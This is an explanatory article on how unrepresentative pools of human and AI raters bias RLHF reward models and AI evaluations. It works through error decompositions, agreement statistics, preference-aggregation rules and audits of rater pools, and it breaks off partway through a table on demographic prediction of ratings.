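# Predicting a Population's Judgments from Raters Who Only Partly Represent It

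## How one group's verdicts can misstate another's

Developers of AI systems depend on people's judgments both to train a model towards the answers people prefer and to test how good the finished model's answers are. Contractors, volunteers and paid specialists give most of these human judgments, and AI models now do a good part of the judging too. The people who will use the system are a different and much larger group, and they may judge differently. Survey researchers face a similar problem, because the people who answer an online questionnaire rarely represent the public, and they developed much of the theory for dealing with it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, compares building a preference dataset to running a survey and argues that a narrow choice of annotators can bias the models that learn from the dataset.

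A *verdict* is one rater's judgment of one item, such as which of two answers is better. The *target population* is the people whose judgments the system should reflect. The *proxy pool* is the raters, human or AI, whose verdicts a developer has.

### From verdicts to a trained model

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. So developers collect *pairwise preference data*, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater preferred. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training. The preferred answer may not be good, because the rater only judged it better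 than the other one.

A second model, the *reward model*, then learns to give each answer a numerical score. The usual rule for connecting scores to verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers,

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a more lopsided vote. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. A real reward model is trained on few verdicts for any one pair and has to generalise across many pairs, but it still fits the preferences of whoever supplied the data. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning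 from human feedback (RLHF). In *Decoding Alignment*, an audit of the public documents on six families of models, Chalkidis (2025) found that several later developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, which still fits it to the raters' verdicts.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an assumption behind this error, that each pair of answers has one stable probability that A wins and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. With enough labels the noise averages out, but the resulting probability describes only the people who gave the labels. A developer who buys ten times as many verdicts from the same pool learns that pool's preference more precisely but learns nothing about anyone else's. The paper also notes that preference datasets typically contain prompts, answers and labels but do not reliably identify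 the rater, so an outsider often cannot check whose preference was recorded.

### Who supplies the verdicts

Public information about who the raters were is best for 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Chalkidis reports that 53% of them lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their model reflected the stated preferences of "a specific group of people". Anthropic's early preference data came from workers in the United States, most of them on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. About 80% of the workers were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

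Volunteer projects attract their own skewed mix of annotators. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAssistant, for which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed data in 35 languages. Despite the project's size, 89.1% of these annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26. At the other extreme of size, Peking University built a safety dataset with 28 internal annotators. Some academic and corporate projects deliberately recruit across countries, but they rely on crowdwork and survey platforms, and crowdwork platforms reach only part of the world.

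Few details are available for more recent commercial models, and Chalkidis found little or nothing on who labelled for the later versions of any of the six families. The available evidence suggests that the labellers are specialists. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in an excerpt on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions workers from data platforms who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Much of the remaining feedback now comes from AI. A model compares answers against written principles, so authority over the verdicts moves to whoever wrote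 the principles and the prompt.

Ziems and colleagues list users who include students with homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for emotional support, and non-native speakers who need a translation. Neither forty young graduates nor $400-an-hour attorneys resemble these users. But the graduates might still prefer the same answers as everyone else, so a demographic mismatch doesn't by itself make raters' judgments wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) also describes an account in which raters serve only to extend the designers' own judgment, and on that account we would expect the raters to resemble the designers. To know how much damage a mismatch does, one has to define the target value and measure how far the raters' verdicts are from it.

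### Splitting the error

Divide people into groups, by age for instance, or by age and country together. For each group g, let p_g be its share of the target population and μ_g the fraction of its members there who prefer answer A. Let q_g be the same group's share of the proxy pool, and m_g the fraction of its members in the pool who prefer A. Then

target value = Σ p_g μ_g

pool value = Σ q_g m_g

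where Σ means a sum over all the groups. Now add and subtract Σ p_g m_g, the figure that the pool's own groups would give if they came in the target's proportions. The difference falls into two parts:

pool value − target value = Σ (q_g − p_g) m_g + Σ p_g (m_g − μ_g)

The left-hand sum is the *composition error*, which arises because groups make up different shares of the pool than of the target. The right-hand sum is the *within-group difference*, which arises because members of the same group judge differently in the pool than in the target.

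Suppose a developer has a health-advice assistant whose users are mostly older, and asks 1,000 raters to choose between two answers, A and B, to the same question. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) use a similar example, a healthcare chatbot with older users, and note that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and more educated than the public.

| Age group | Share of target | Share of pool | Prefer A in the target | Prefer A in the pool |
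|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or over | 60% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Under 55 | 40% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |

In the pool, 60% prefer A (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 65). The developer can see the pool's figures and, with some research, find the target's age shares. Reweighting the pool to match those shares gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 65 = 50%, so the composition error is 10 points. But only 30% of older people in the target prefer A, compared with 40% of the older raters, so the true figure is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 65 = 44%. The remaining 6 points come from this within-group difference, which the developer can't detect from the available data.

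A's Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's based on the pool's verdicts, equal to B's based on the corrected shares, and 0.24 lower based on the true preference. A reward model fitted to the pool's verdicts would push the assistant towards the answer that most of its users like less.

Economists use the same algebra, which they call Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, for questions such as whether one hospital has fewer deaths because its patients are healthier or because its care is better. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) give it in this form in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* and warn that the split depends on the order in which the parts are swapped. In the health example, measuring the composition error with the target's judgments, μ_g, instead of the pool's makes it 14 points and leaves only 2 for within-group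 difference, though the total is still 16. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026), which uses the terms "composition" and "structure" effects, includes this choice in its formula as an adjustable weight. A practical reason to prefer the 10-and-6 version for predicting a population's judgments is that its composition term needs only the pool's verdicts and the target's shares, which a developer can obtain. That term is therefore exactly the amount of error that putting the groups in proportion will remove.

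The two parts can also have opposite signs, in which case correcting only one can increase the error. If 55% of the target's older people preferred A and the example were otherwise unchanged, the truth would be 59%. The raw pool's 60% would be almost right, but only because a composition error of plus 10 points offsets a within-group difference of minus 9. Correcting the age shares would move the estimate to 50%, which is 9 points too low. This happens in real surveys. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, cites a comparison of 17 online samples in which weighting increased the error in 12.

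Another source of error is a group missing from the pool. It has no m_g, so no adjustment can recover its judgment. If the estimate simply leaves the group out, the extra error is the group's share of the target multiplied by the gap between everyone else's judgment and its own. If the example had no older raters, the remaining raters would prefer A at 65%, which is correct for younger people, but the missing 60% of the target prefer it at 30%. The error would be 0.6 × 35, or 21 points. At best, a developer could put limits on the answer by considering the most extreme views the missing group might hold.

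The other source of error is sampling noise, the chance variation in who takes part. With 1,000 raters and a result of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a conventional 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%. The true figure, 44%, is far outside that range. With 100,000 raters from the same source, the interval would shrink to about 59.7% to 60.3% but still be centered on the wrong number. Noise matters more once a developer corrects for the mismatch, because the 200 older raters then have to represent 60% of the target population, which lowers the effective number of raters.

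The discussion so far assumes that a verdict expresses a judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many do not, because people answer without holding an opinion or make one up from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If m_g depends that much on how carefully people answer, a difference between pool and target may partly be a difference in care, which comparing the groups' ages would not reveal.

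In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how much an unbalanced annotator pool damages the model trained on it. They took 3,000 real tweets with known shares of "offensive" verdicts and simulated a population in which half the people flag tweets less readily and half more readily. Then they trained classifiers on balanced and unbalanced sets of annotators. The more the two groups differed, the further the unbalanced classifiers' predicted probabilities drifted from the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. Their yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed from that of the balanced classifier, because moving a share from 85% to 75% doesn't change the majority. For hate speech, which is rarer in the data, the results on the full set of tweets were unstable and showed no such effect. A developer who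 checks only whether a model picks the majority label may therefore miss the problem, except on items where opinion is closely divided, such as the health question (60% against 44%).

### Two assumptions behind every correction

To estimate the target's verdicts from the pool's, a developer has to assume overlap and exchangeability. *Overlap* means that each kind of person in the target also appears in the pool. *Exchangeability* means that people with the same recorded traits judge alike in the pool and in the target, so that m_g equals μ_g. Mercer takes these assumptions from the study of cause and effect, where researchers who cannot run an experiment face the same difficulty, and adds a third condition, that the mix of people in the sample matches the mix in the population. Random sampling secures all three on average, but a pool of volunteers or contractors secures none of them. If overlap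 and exchangeability hold, a developer who knows each group's share of the target can still correct a wrong mix by weighting each group's verdicts by that share.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes a *diverse* pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a *representative* one, which contains them in roughly the population's proportions. A diverse pool gives overlap, and a representative one also gives the right mix. Neither guarantees exchangeability, since a pool can have the right number of 70-year-olds and those 70-year-olds can still judge differently from others their age.

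Exchangeability and overlap both apply to the content being rated as well as to the raters. Guerdan and colleagues write exchangeability as P_s(Y|W) = P_t(Y|W), where W includes both the rater's traits and the content. This means that the chance of each possible rating Y, given W, is the same in the source data and in the target. If the raters judged only short factual questions and the users ask about chronic pain, overlap fails even if the two groups match perfectly on age. Overlap can also fail without being noticed. Guerdan and colleagues point out that crowdworkers may opt out of rating sensitive content, so the mix of raters can differ from one item to the next.

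Whether exchangeability holds depends on which traits the developer records. Suppose older raters judge differently from older users only because more of them are confident with computers. In both the pool and the target, confident older people prefer A at a rate of 45%, and other older people at 25%. Three quarters of the pool's older raters are confident, so their overall rate is 40%. Only a quarter of the target's older people are, so their overall rate is 30%. If the developer records this trait and finds out how common it is in the target, the 6 points of within-group difference become composition error, which the developer can remove to get the correct estimate of 44%.

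The pool of 1,000 contains only 50 older raters who are not confident with computers, yet they have to represent 45% of the target population. Splitting the groups by another trait or two will leave some empty. Finer groups make exchangeability more plausible, but they also make it harder to maintain overlap, and I know of no method that avoids this tradeoff.

In surveys, a lack of exchangeability seems to cause the most error. *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, a University of Maryland dissertation, compared ten online surveys with a large US government survey on six measures of civic engagement, and split each survey's error into parts for exchangeability, overlap and composition. A lack of exchangeability accounted for a large majority of the error. Civic engagement may be a hard case, since people who sign up for surveys are plausibly also more likely to sign up for other things.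 The error could be smaller for preferences between chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that matching on age, sex and education has removed most of it.

### What agreement scores measure

Researchers can check whether one rater or group can stand in for another by having both judge the same items and comparing their verdicts. They report the comparison in several ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

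Suppose two raters each look at 100 answers and mark the harmful ones. Both flag the same 4, each flags 6 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 84. Their *percentage agreement* is 88%, but two raters who each flagged a tenth of the answers at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with many raters, missing ratings and graded scales. Here it is 0.34.

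A chance-corrected agreement score depends on how one defines chance agreement. *Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of cultural and personal preferences in language models, reports 96.3% raw agreement between annotators and a Brennan–Prediger coefficient of 0.926. This coefficient always sets chance agreement at one half when there are two options. For the 100 answers above, it is 0.76, while kappa is 0.33.

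*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If younger raters score three answers 3, 4 and 5 and older raters score them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, even though the older raters score every answer two points lower. A high correlation may be good enough for ranking the answers, but it is no use for predicting how satisfied older users will be.

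Agreement between individuals also reveals a difference between groups far less clearly than comparing the share of each group that prefers A. In the health example, those shares differ by 25 points. But two younger raters picked at random agree on A or B about 54.5% of the time, and a younger and an older rater from the pool agree 47% of the time, a difference of only 7.5 points.

High agreement within a pool of raters does not make the pool a good proxy. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly on how well they agreed with its own researchers, whereas Anthropic did not filter its workers on agreement. Such screening can remove careless raters, but it can also remove careful raters who see things differently, some of whom may judge as the users would.

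## Choosing the target population and checking who the raters are

Before correcting the judgments of a pool of raters, a developer has to define a correct result by deciding whose judgments count and how to combine them when people disagree. The developer can then check whether the raters, and the material they rated, cover the target well enough for a correction to work.

### Whose judgments count

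For most consumer products, the natural target is the people who use them, because the answers affect them. Users can differ a good deal from the general public. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. AI use rises steeply with education and falls with age, so weighting this sample to match all adults, as survey researchers usually do, would shift it towards people who don't use AI and "inject bias rather than remove it".

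No census counts AI users, so Zou had to construct the target population. Zou started with the number of US adults in each combination of age and education, then multiplied each number by an estimate of the share of that group who use AI. These estimates were based on adoption rates that the Pew Research Center publishes separately for age and for education. Weighting the sample to match these targets reduced precision only a little, leaving it as precise as a sample of about 1,800 equally weighted respondents. Matching industry as well reduced that to about 1,300.

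The choice of target population can reverse a result. In the health example, 60% of the assistant's users are 55 or over. Suppose only 40% of all adults are. A developer who polled a perfect sample of users would correctly find that 44% prefer A. Weighting those verdicts to match the age mix of all adults would change the figure to 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 65 = 51%, and A would appear to have a majority.

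"Users" is still ambiguous. People whom the assistant served badly may have stopped using it, and a developer who hopes to win them back needs their judgments too. The developer also has to choose whether to count people or conversations, because some people use an assistant much more than others. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people how often they used language models before having them rate live conversations with 21 of them. About 7% used one every day, and 11% less than once a year. If the health assistant's younger users each hold three times as many conversations as the older ones, people who prefer A account for 53% of conversations but only 44% of users.

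The reason to poll all adults is legitimacy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes an "authority" model, in which raters have a say because of who they are, not what they know. They work like a small legislature, so they must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to be guided by them. This model suits rules that affect everyone, such as whether an assistant should take sides in politics.

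Sometimes the people who bear the consequences of a system are not its users. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) includes kidney allocation among its test cases. Hospital staff would use such a system, but patients would gain or lose by it, and they can't simply switch to another product.

For questions of fact, specialists are the better target. If answer A gives the wrong dose of a medicine, it is wrong no matter how many users like it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting the rating task so that each part can have its own raters. Clinicians could judge whether the health assistant's answers are accurate, and users whether they are clear and considerate.

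### Combining people who disagree

Among users of the health assistant, 44% prefer A and 56% prefer B. A developer could aim for the mean (44% for A), the majority verdict (B), the whole distribution (including the split by age), or the best result for the worst-served group. The table shows the share of people who would get the answer they prefer if the assistant didn't have users' ages and had to treat everyone alike.

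| What the assistant does | 55 or over | Under 55 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 30% | 65% | 44% |
| Always gives B | 70% | 35% | 56% |
| Gives A 44% of the time, B 56% | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Gives each half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Following the majority pleases the most people and is the usual way to settle a dispute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they can expect to win on other questions. That argument is weak if younger users lose on most questions. Alternating between the answers raises their figure from 35% to 50% but lowers the overall figure by 6 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to compromise by maximizing average welfare while capping the harm to any person or group.

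A mean is the easiest summary to estimate and to put a margin of error on, and with graded ratings it also reflects how much people like an answer. Estimating the full distribution takes more raters, but it lets others choose a different summary later. It is also better suited to describing what a community thinks, because disagreement is part of the answer.

All of these figures except a mean of graded ratings ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose people who prefer A gain 3 units of welfare from getting it, while those who prefer B gain 2. Always giving A produces 0.44 × 3 = 1.32 units per person and always giving B produces 0.56 × 2 = 1.12, so A is better on average even though most people prefer B. If the gains were equal, B would be better, but the recorded verdicts would be the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves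 more generally that when people differ in type, no method can reliably rank answers by average welfare from anonymous pairwise verdicts. Knowing which verdicts came from the same person makes an approximate correction possible.

A single reward fitted to everyone's verdicts ranks answers by something else, the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader:

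| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but under the Bradley–Terry model they win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so a fitted reward ranks them first. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. A reader who gains 1 unit from an answer picks it 73% of the time, and one who gains 3 units picks it 95% of the time, so tripling the benefit adds only 22 percentage points.

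The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. In another of the paper's examples, raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% is enough to change which of the other two answers ranks first. This effect remains even with unlimited verdicts.

Pairwise verdicts alone can't identify the worst-served group, because they show how much more a person likes one answer than another but not how well off that person is overall. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would change none of its choices, yet it could change which group is worst off. For this reason, Shirali and colleagues find that the verdicts determine a ranking only when it is based on a weighted average of people's rewards. A developer who wants to help the worst-off must also supply a baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the welfare each person would get if the system chose at random.

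*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *population-proportional alignment*, which gives each answer a probability tied to the share of people who rank it first, instead of picking a single winner. In its strictest form, the probability equals that share, as in the third row of the table for the health assistant. This keeps minority preferences represented and limits the damage from a poor estimate. If an error in the rater pool moves A's support from 49% to 51%, a winner-takes-all system switches answers, while a proportional system barely changes.

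With three or more answers, pairwise verdicts don't fully determine first choices. If half of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X, every pairwise contest is a tie and nobody puts Y first. If all six orderings are equally common, every contest is also a tie, but a third of people put Y first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the verdicts and choose a policy close to that range. Proportionality makes sense for tone or length but much less for safety, where few people would want a dangerous answer to appear 5% of the time because 5% of raters liked it.

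*Maximal lotteries* deal with a different problem, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that a random draw wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. It does not require that one score explain everyone's choices, and adding a near-copy of an option does not change the other options' probabilities. But it is not proportional, because an option that beats every other gets all the probability, so the health assistant would always give B.

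Maximal lotteries also depend heavily on the mix of people. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* where English speakers prefer model 1 to both of its rivals, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. Model 1 gets all the probability when 51% of users are English speakers but only about half when 49% are. The paper's alternative, the *robust lottery*, maximizes the win rate in the group where it is lowest. On votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers split the votes into four groups by language, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models and raised the lowest group's win rate. It doesn't need exact population shares, but the developer still has to decide which groups to protect.

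### Comparing the pool with the target

The audit starts with a list of traits to record. A trait is worth recording if it plausibly affects verdicts and the developer can find out how common it is in the target population. Age meets both conditions for the health assistant. Confidence with computers affects verdicts too, but no census measures it, so the developer would have to survey users to find out how common it is.

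The categories also have to match those in the population data. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity in their own words and got 264 different descriptions, which they had to sort into groups. When they compared their UK and US samples with the census, they had to leave out non-binary participants, because the census data had no matching category.

The next step is to set the target and the pool side by side. For the health example, with 1,000 raters, the comparison looks like this:

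| Group | Share of target | Raters in pool | Share of pool | Target ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or over, confident with computers | 15% | 150 | 15% | 1 |
| 55 or over, not confident | 45% | 50 | 5% | 9 |
| Under 55 | 40% | 800 | 80% | 0.5 |

The last column shows how far each group is under- or overrepresented. The ratio for older people as a whole is 3, but the pool has the right share of confident older people and far too few of the others. The middle row has only 50 raters, a quarter of whom prefer A, so the standard error for that group alone is about 6 percentage points. Splitting them evenly across five regions would leave 10 in each, with a standard error of about 14 points.

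Kirk and colleagues tried to resample their UK and US participants to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In a sample of 300, an exact match required 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and the data contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Resampling reduced the US sample from 297 eligible people to 230, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by about 7 percentage points. The researchers note that a smaller sample is also likely to be less representative on unrecorded traits.

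Broad categories can hide groups that have no raters. In the same dataset, 94% of the participants from the Middle East came from Israel, so a developer who took them to represent the whole region would be badly misled. No category represents people who rarely go online, because all of the participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in online studies.

When a cell is empty, the developer can recruit people to fill it, merge it with a similar cell, or exclude the missing group from the claim. Merging is the easiest option, but it assumes that the two groups judge alike, and the developer can't test that assumption with the data.

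### Dropouts and quality filters

The final judgments often come from fewer people than signed up. Of the 1,500 participants in PRISM, 104 completed the opening survey but never rated a conversation. The audit should therefore describe the pool of raters at each stage, from recruitment to the final dataset.

People who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay in ways that demographics don't show. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which tested how well AI models could predict people's survey answers, recontacted 1,458 participants for a second wave, and 406 did not complete it. The researchers suspect that those who left differed in attentiveness as well as demographics. They tested their method on people who had not returned, using first-wave answers, and found that including them would have lowered accuracy by a few points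 without changing the ranking of the methods. Keeping some data on everyone who starts makes this check possible.

Developers also deliberately remove raters whose work seems poor. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 US raters judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, then discarded 19 raters for problems such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The published breakdowns from before and after this filter show that it removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. With numbers this small, some of the difference may be chance. Even if the filter correctly identified poor work, it changed whose judgments the dataset represents.

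A stricter filter can change the verdicts considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and their filter reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In PRISM, the typical rater who had rated pairs of very similar items was this inconsistent on 56% of them, and one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

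In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters therefore leaves a stricter pool. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a table of ages and genders would not reveal the change.

We don't know which pool is closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers reflect no real opinion, and they found that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. But if most prompts are harmful, random answers would pull the average towards the middle of the scale and make careless people look permissive. Inconsistent people are also part of the target population, and some may hold mild or mixed views that a rating scale captures badly. It is also still unclear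 whether filtering leads to better reward models.

Filtering can also make a correction worse. Suppose a quality check in the health example removes the 50 older raters who are not confident with computers, because they work slowly or click the wrong button. Of the remaining older raters, 45% prefer A, so the age-corrected estimate rises from 50% to 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 65 = 53%. The true figure is 44%, so the error grows from 6 points to 9. A developer can guard against this by reporting the estimate with and without the filter. If the two differ, the developer should look more closely at the raters who failed the check before discarding them.

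### Checking the material

Developers need to compare the prompts with the target population's, as they do the raters. They can sort a sample of real conversations by topic, language and difficulty, and compare each category's share with its share in the rated data, preferably separately for each group of users. Zou found that the share of people who use AI for coding falls by about 4 percentage points with each decade of age, while the share who use it to look up information rises slightly. A dataset could have the right number of older raters and coding prompts and still contain few of the questions that older people ask.

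A model's ranking can also depend on the topic. PRISM participants ranked the small open model zephyr-7b highly in conversations about controversial subjects, but not when they could choose any topic. Two thirds of the conversations in PRISM's design were about values or controversy, so its overall ranking is a poor guide for a product used mostly for recipes and homework.

The candidate answers also matter, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. If everyone in the target population wants advice that takes religious faith seriously but both candidate answers are secular, the verdicts will show only which secular answer raters prefer, and reweighting the raters cannot recover the population's preference about faith.

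In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. They showed each person 20 of the prompts in a local language and asked them to choose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers represented opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

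The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position was the average of these scores. In every country most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers preferred each of the four combinations of values.

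The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two scales. On answers that humans had already labelled, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time. In English, almost all the models' scores were secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

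The researchers got the 41% figure by taking the lowest score any model reached on each of the two scales and counting the people who scored at or above both. It measures how much of the human range the models covered, so the other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the Llama answer, which may have removed some of the people who were happiest with a typical model's style. Still, the gap is large, and it concerns two of the best-established differences in values around the world.

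Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, which makes an answer less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one. In practice, they asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

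Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer models towards each of the four kinds of values with several standard training methods. All worked poorly on PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 models, and much better on deliberately varied answers from a single model. The team used the technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

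Varied candidate answers can reveal preferences that ordinary sampling hides, but developers still have to decide how to combine those preferences. A single fitted reward depends on which alternatives raters saw, so changing the candidates can change which answer ranks first. Developers should therefore record how the candidates were produced and who rated them, and keep each rater's verdicts linked so they can analyze the groups separately.

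## How far demographics predict a rater's judgments

Putting groups into the right proportions changes an estimate only if the groups judge differently. The formula for the composition error makes this easy to see. The shares q_g and p_g each add up to 1, so subtracting the pool's overall figure, m̄, from every group's figure leaves the total unchanged:

composition error = Σ (q_g − p_g)(m_g − m̄)

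Each group's contribution to the composition error is the error in its share multiplied by the difference between its judgment and the average. In the health example, older raters contribute (0.2 − 0.6) × (40 − 60), or 8 points, and younger raters (0.8 − 0.4) × (65 − 60), or 2 points. If both groups had preferred A at a rate of 60%, the shortage of older raters would have caused no composition error for age weighting to correct.

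### Differences between groups

Much of the early evidence comes from ratings of offensive language. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, describe a 2022 study in which Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated text in African American English as more toxic. Averaging over all the texts could have hidden both gaps because they run in opposite directions. The 2023 DICES dataset contains ratings of chatbot safety. In one of its two sets, every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups there could not be due to their having seen different conversations.

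In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five chatbot answers each for five qualities. Gender predicted ratings of toxicity and stereotyping, age predicted ratings of helpfulness, and politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. That figure comes from a regression on ordered ratings, so it is probably a change in odds, which would lower a probability of 50% to 45%.

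People in the same group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the researchers compared. Yet the differences between groups affected the models trained on their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity in their answers than models trained on men's ratings. The prompts were all about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters, so the gender gap may be smaller for everyday questions.

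The traits that matter most differ between studies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that gender, education and cultural region were most consistently related to the values people want an AI to have, while age and familiarity with language models mattered only occasionally. People with graduate degrees asked more often for truthfulness and caution and less often for politeness. In HUMAINE, a large evaluation of chatbots, age mattered most.

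### Predicting individual raters

If demographics strongly shape judgments, a model given a rater's demographics along with the text should predict that person's ratings better than a model given only the text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks in *Beyond Demographics*. In their data, 2,614 people rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were, giving 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. Every dataset recorded the raters' age, gender, race and education.

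The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version saw only the text. Others also saw the rater's four traits, ID number, or both. The researchers divided the data in two ways. In the split by item, the test texts were new, but the model had seen other ratings by the same people. In the split by annotator, the test raters were new.

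| Information added to the text | New texts, familiar raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Four demographic traits | Somewhat better than text alone | About the same as text alone |
| Rater's ID | Much better | About the same |
| Traits and ID | About the same as ID alone | About the same |

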